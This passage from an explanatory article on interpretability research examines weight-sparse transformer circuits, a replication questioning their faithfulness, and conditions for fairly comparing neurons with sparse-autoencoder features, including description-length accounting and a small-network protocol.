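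The main comparison used a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, so they predicted Python code equally well overall. Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how circuit size was counted. Gao and colleagues measured size mainly in edges, but their search removed only nodes. In a dense model, nearly every pair of nodes in neighbouring positions is connected by a nonzero weight that counts as an edge, even if most of these weights have little effect. A search that also removed edges might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

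### How one circuit closes a string

The published circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, in which each token has a query and each token it can look back at has a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of that token's value the attention head copies.

1. **Reading the opening quote.** According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), one residual channel encodes single quotes and another encodes double quotes.
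2. **Detecting any quote.** Neuron 985 in the first MLP block is positive for both kinds of quote. Adding the two channels would produce this pattern.
3. **Identifying the type.** Neuron 460 in the same block is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Subtracting one channel from the other would produce this.
4. **Copying the type.** An attention head in layer 10 uses the output of neuron 985 as its key and the output of neuron 460 as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head looks back to the opening quote and copies its type.
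5. **Choosing the closing quote.** A positive copied value favours a double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

To see how the copying works, suppose the query is 1, the opening quote's key is 5, and the keys of the 19 other tokens are 0. The opening quote receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89.

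In this task, one of the two neurons marks where the quote is and the other marks which type it is. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The others may contribute to different behaviours. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code, only some had exactly one meaning.

### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

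The circuit for closing brackets led to a more demanding test. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake that nested list for a flat one.

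The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and the mistake also appeared in dense models of similar ability. The unpruned model also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched open brackets. These results are stronger evidence than circuit size, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the unpruned model would behave on new inputs.

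Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit also needed some manual simplification. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples from the task.

### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the larger model had more ways to arrange its connections. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

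Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could narrow this gap, but current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and they expect sparse models to remain at some disadvantage on any hardware. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team describes having to train a special model as a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

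### A replication that questions the circuits

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme posted a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. It tested two-layer models, trained on simple stories, on three language tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, choosing between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

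The circuits also looked readable, but the author presented four lines of evidence that they could misrepresent what the model does.

The first was a nonsense task, in which the search had to find a circuit that continued phrases such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for male names and "when" for female names. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for a similar loss on the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search had probably assembled a new mechanism from existing parts.

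The second concerned attention. In the original model, one head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and it worked only because the search had kept value channels that were nearly inactive except on names. The circuit therefore did not show how the original model finds the name.

Third, some nodes changed their meaning when the rest of the model was switched off. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

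The fourth line of evidence came from tests on new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The training examples always paired a male and a female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 found a circuit that met the loss target. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

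Layer normalisation may explain part of the problem. If many nodes each push the model slightly towards the correct answer, a circuit that keeps only a few of them has smaller activations. The final normalisation then enlarges these activations, which gives the few nodes a strong effect. With the normalisation factors fixed at their values in the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But fixing the factors improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another, so it did not solve the problem.

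### How far the criticism reaches

The replication counts against the search for circuits, but its author says it provides little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. Its circuits may also be less faithful than the originals, because the author set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, which surprised one commenter who had generally found the opposite. The author later thought averages might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun.

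Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces a supposedly irrelevant activation with its values on other inputs instead of its average. The bracket circuit has independent support because it predicted the complete model's mistakes. The 16-fold difference has less support because it depends on the search finding real circuits in both models. The replication's sparse models were 8 to 32 times wider than its dense model, so the search had more nodes it could combine into a false circuit. The replication's author recommends repeating the size comparison with a more faithful search.

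Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures in that work. A search can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, so the remaining circuit gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The commenter suggested testing circuits with adversarial ablations, as in VPD, and suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons might have the same problem.

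Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution instead of training switches to minimise the loss, so the small neuron circuits they found in ordinary models are probably less affected by this problem. Gao and colleagues found that trained switches gave much smaller circuits than attribution did. A search that finds smaller circuits is therefore not necessarily a fairer way to compare neurons with SAE features.

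### Readable neurons as a baseline

The 16-fold difference is between two networks, each described by its own units. It doesn't show how neurons compare with learned features, because Gao and colleagues did not measure SAE circuits on the same tasks. It is also only weak evidence about neurons in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that this is not true of dense models.

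Equal pretraining loss is a fair basis for comparing the models' abilities, but it leaves out the difference in computing power. With the same computing power, a dense model would predict code much better than a sparse one. Learned descriptions of ordinary models also lose some performance: for the more accurate version of the VPD decomposition, the loss was equivalent to roughly a factor of four in computing power, compared with 100 to 1,000 for sparse training. The gap is large, though the two figures come from different models and the first excludes the computing power used to train the decomposition.

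Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. In one test, they took a string that began with a double quote, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

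Each bridge works like an SAE whose hidden units are the sparse model's channels. Explaining an ordinary model this way therefore means using a learned basis again, which introduces a translation error that using neurons directly would avoid.

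## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

When researchers compare neurons with learned features, the two usually differ in several ways at once, as the sparse and dense Python models did. The table lists ten such comparisons. It leaves out the board-game and weight-sparse experiments because they did not score neurons and learned features on the same network.

| Study and network | Place in the network | Units on each side | Sparsity matched? | Measure | Ahead |
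|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, AlexNet | Last convolutional layer | 256 neurons, 256 random axes | Yes, top 0.5% of responses | Concepts detected | Neurons |
| Colin and colleagues, ResNet50 and VGG16 | Many layers | 80 neurons, 80 learned directions per network | No | People recognising a pattern | Learned directions |
| Elhage and colleagues, absolute-value network | Hidden layer after ReLU | 40 neurons, 100 true features | Not applicable | Features per neuron | Neurons for common features, directions for very rare ones |
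| Braun and colleagues, 100-function network | Weights | 50 neurons, 100 components | No | Units needed per input | Components |
| Nanda and colleagues, addition modulo 113 | MLP activations | 512 neurons, 10 directions | No | Loss with only these units | Directions |
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer transformer | MLP activations | 512 neurons, 4,096 features | No | Blind ratings, automated scores | Features |
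| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia-70M | Residual stream | 512 coordinates, 1,024 features | Only for PCA and ICA | Automated scores | Features, barely in the last layer |
| Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M | MLP outputs, attention outputs, residual stream | 512 coordinates, 32,768 features at each place | Range of circuit sizes | Faithfulness, completeness | Features |
| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MLP activations for neurons, MLP outputs for features | 14,336 neurons, 32,768 features per layer | Range of circuit sizes | Faithfulness, completeness | About equal |
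| Mueller and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream | 2,304 coordinates, an SAE dictionary | No | Swapping a concept | Coordinates |

No row in the table matches neurons and learned features on everything, but the differences listed in the columns explain most of the disagreements between studies. Bau and colleagues compared neurons with random axes, while Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions, so their results do not conflict.

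The place in the network and the search method account for the different results on subject-verb agreement, but they can't explain why features beat residual-stream coordinates in one study and lost to them in another. The first study measured whether a language model could describe when a feature fires, while the second measured whether swapping the feature changed the answer. The second also let a mask select any number of coordinates, so features gained nothing from representing a concept in a few units.

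Learned directions did better than the given axes in all three tests of readability, but tests of control over the output gave mixed results. In one practical test, Marks and colleagues tried to remove gender from a classifier of professions, trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. They used extra labels to choose which units to remove. Removing features raised accuracy for the group classified least accurately from 24.4% to 62.9%, while removing neurons raised it only to 41.5%. However, some of these "neurons" were coordinates with no nonlinearity before them.

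The data matter too, as the absolute-value networks show, so two studies can disagree and both be right about their own networks.

### Nine conditions

1. **Take both sets of units from the same vector.** Using MLP activations instead of outputs made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Even the final comparison by Arora and colleagues has neurons on one side of the block's last matrix and SAE features on the other. Training the SAE on the activations would remove this difference.
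2. **Match the number of active units, or test a whole range.** Otherwise sparsity alone can raise the scores, as it may have done in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with the default basis.
3. **Allow for the size of the dictionary.** With 73,728 units to choose from, the best unit in a dictionary with random directions detected concepts almost as well as the best unit in a fully trained one.
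4. **Use the same attribution method and tune it for both sides.** *RelP* (2025) reports better faithfulness than with integrated gradients for neuron circuits, and for feature circuits without attention and MLP errors. The method's name is not enough, because there are several versions of integrated gradients. Some interpolate between two inputs and others between two values of the unit itself. In Arora and colleagues' comparison on MIB, the average errors of two versions were 0.10 and 0.16.
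5. **Charge the reconstruction error to the dictionary.** The error in Marks and colleagues' Pythia SAEs made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Yet each error node counted as only one unit.
6. **Use the same scorer and hide where each unit came from.** The rules for skipping units also matter. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, so their rarest features could not lower the dictionary's average.
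7. **Include random and untrained controls.** When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a transformer with shuffled weights, many features fired on a single token and were easy to describe. The researchers could make little sense of the others.
8. **Test on held-out data, including data of a different kind.** Marks and colleagues began their faithfulness test at layer 2 because earlier units respond to particular words, which may not appear in the held-out sentences. In the weight-sparse replication, many circuits that worked on ordinary sentences failed when both names had the same gender.
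9. **State the cost of training.** Neurons cost nothing extra. Cunningham and colleagues trained each dictionary on up to 50 million activation vectors in under an hour on one GPU, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors. Learned baselines need a fair budget too. Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on only about 4 million residual-stream vectors because it converged slowly.

### Paying for a larger dictionary

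Suppose two descriptions each use 20 active units per token, but one chooses them from 4,096 features and the other from 512 neurons. The description with 4,096 features has more ways to fit each token. A comparison can account for this by counting the bits needed to specify which units are active. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k units from n, where C is the binomial coefficient, so specifying one choice takes log₂ C(n, k) bits.

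Naming 20 of 4,096 features takes about 179 bits, and naming 20 of 512 neurons takes about 118. The difference is about three bits per active unit, because there are eight (2³) times as many features as neurons. With 179 bits, a researcher could name about 35 active neurons.

A complete description also needs each unit's value. At seven bits per value, the totals are:

| Description | Bits for names | Bits for values | Total |
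|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 512 neurons | 118 | 140 | 258 |
| 20 of 4,096 features | 179 | 140 | 319 |
| 25 of 512 neurons | 140 | 175 | 315 |
| 35 of 512 neurons | 180 | 245 | 425 |

Because each extra neuron also needs a value, the fair match for 20 features is about 25 neurons rather than 35. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, it is about 34 neurons.

A simple test compares two ways of replacing the activations. The first keeps the 25 most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. The second uses the reconstruction from 20 features. Whichever worsens the model's text prediction less is the better description for that number of bits.

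The neurons might well do worse, because a layer can have hundreds of them active on one token. If half of the 512 neurons were active, describing them all would take about 2,300 bits. The dictionary needs far fewer bits, partly because it leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct.

### Description length as a common currency

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use this kind of calculation to choose dictionaries. They imagine transmitting a layer's activations by sending the decoder once and then, for each token, the active units and their values. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the best dictionary has the shortest description length among those that are accurate enough.

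They give a simple upper limit for the bits per token,

L0 × (B + log₂ D),

where D is the number of units in the dictionary and B is the number of bits per value. The limit is somewhat higher than the binomial count because it also pays for the order of the active units, which doesn't matter.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates of the residual stream takes 5,376. An extreme dictionary would have one unit for every possible 128-token text, with only one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, which is the product of B and log₂ D, but the formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the gap between it and the extreme dictionary is much smaller than the published figures show. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison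 is slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

A fairer comparison fixes the permitted error first and then compares description lengths. In one experiment, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the MNIST digits all had about the same error on test images. Dictionaries with few units, many of them active, learned small dots and fragments. Very large dictionaries with few active units learned nearly complete digits. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

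Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting. If a unit is active with probability p, saying whether it is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one unit for each, or three units for "only A", "only B" and "both".

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two units | L0, three units | Bits, two units | Bits, three units |
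|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting always lowers L0, so a sparsity penalty favours it, but splitting shortens the description only if the combination is common enough to justify its own unit.

However, a short description is not necessarily easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried choosing dictionaries by total information, but the totals did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of active features and low error could have the lowest totals. Fixing the error in advance removes one source of this problem, but the units of a compact code may still be uninterpretable.

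Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each unit separately and combine the explanations. The separate effects of the six interchangeable neurons in the "an" group don't add up to their joint effect, so they would fail this requirement, but counting bits would not reveal the failure.

The measure also understates human effort, because doubling a dictionary adds only one bit per active unit but doubles the number of units someone has to interpret.

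The number of bits per token that the decoder adds to an explanation depends on how much text the explanation covers. A decoder for 4,096 features and 512 neurons has about 2.1 million weights, or 17 million bits at eight bits each. Spread over 8 billion tokens, that is negligible. Over a test set of 10,000 tokens, it adds about 1,700 bits per token, more than five times the number needed to describe the active features. A fair comparison should count these bits when a large dictionary is trained to explain one narrow behaviour, since an explanation that uses neurons needs no decoder.

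### How equal sparsity can handicap one side

An SAE can learn the wrong features if its number of active units doesn't suit the data, so a comparison that gives both bases the same number can be unfair. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this on synthetic activations with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, where an average of two features were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active units) of 2 learned all five perfectly. The paper then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The units for four of the features each absorbed some of the fifth feature's direction if it tended to occur with those four, or some of the opposite direction if it tended to be absent when they were present.

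This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. Suppose feature A is active, B accompanies it 60% of the time, and both have strength 1. If the limit allows only A's unit to fire, a unit that points exactly along A misses B and has an average squared error of 0.6. Adding 0.6 times B's direction to the unit lowers the error to 0.24, but the unit then responds to two features.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When only five units could be active, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, while an SAE trained with that limit had an error of 2.73 and mixed its features. A researcher comparing the two by sparsity and reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many units correct, while setting it too low affected every unit.

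This problem depends on correlations, which are common in language. It arose without superposition, since the features were perpendicular and there were fewer of them than dimensions.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from how strongly the dictionary's directions overlap with ordinary activations. If each direction represents one feature, most should be nearly perpendicular to any given activation vector. In the toy network, the overlap was smallest at the correct L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features also detected labelled concepts best at an L0 of about 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

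The value of 200 is an estimate for particular layers and dictionaries of 32,768 units. The researchers also found signs that a single L0 can be too high for some units and too low for others. Still, comparing 20 neurons with 20 features could force the dictionary to mix concepts that it would separate with more active units.

Forcing a trained model's neurons to be sparse changes what the layer does. Training the model with sparse neurons from the start avoids this, but doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, as Bricken and colleagues found when they trained models with only one neuron active at a time.

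They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features.

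A fair comparison should report how neurons and learned features compare at the same description length, and how they compare when each has the sparsity that suits it best. If a different unit does better in each case, the result depends on how sparsity was chosen.

### A protocol for a small network

The following protocol uses a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on simple stories. One person with a single GPU could run most of it.

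1. **Check the method on known answers.** Run the whole procedure on two absolute-value networks. With three features and six neurons, it should favour neurons. With 100 very rare features and 40 neurons, it should not.
2. **Divide the text into three parts.** Use one to train the dictionaries, one to choose settings and one for the final tests. Record every activation just after the ReLU.
3. **Prepare the bases.** Use the neurons, one random rotation, PCA, and SAEs with 512, 1,024 and 4,096 features. Train each size of SAE at five values of L0, such as 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, with three sets of starting weights. That makes 45 SAEs, or about two days of computing if each takes an hour. Add a 4,096-feature dictionary with a frozen random decoder.
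4. **Measure loss against bits.** Replace the layer's activations with each SAE's reconstruction. For the other bases without a dictionary, keep the k largest values, ignoring their signs, and vary k. Plot the rise in prediction loss against the description length, with one extra bit per value for rotated axes and PCA because their values can be negative. Compare the bases at a rise chosen in advance, such as 0.05.
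5. **Score readability.** Sample 100 units from each basis, mix them together and hide their sources. Use examples from the whole range of activations, and test each description on new text. Report how many units never fire instead of silently dropping them.
6. **Compare circuits for one behaviour.** Choose a task such as matching a pronoun to a name. Rank the units with both integrated gradients and RelP, and use the validation text to choose the better method for each basis. Measure faithfulness and completeness on sentences with new names and a new structure. Report the SAE results with and without error nodes.
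7. **Repeat the readability test on shuffled weights.** Shuffle the transformer's weights, train new SAEs and score them alongside the shuffled network's neurons. Check whether the SAEs' lead over neurons shrinks.
8. **Report each result separately.** Give the description length, readability and circuit size for every basis, with the variation between training runs and the computing time. Count a difference as a win only if it is clearly larger than that variation.
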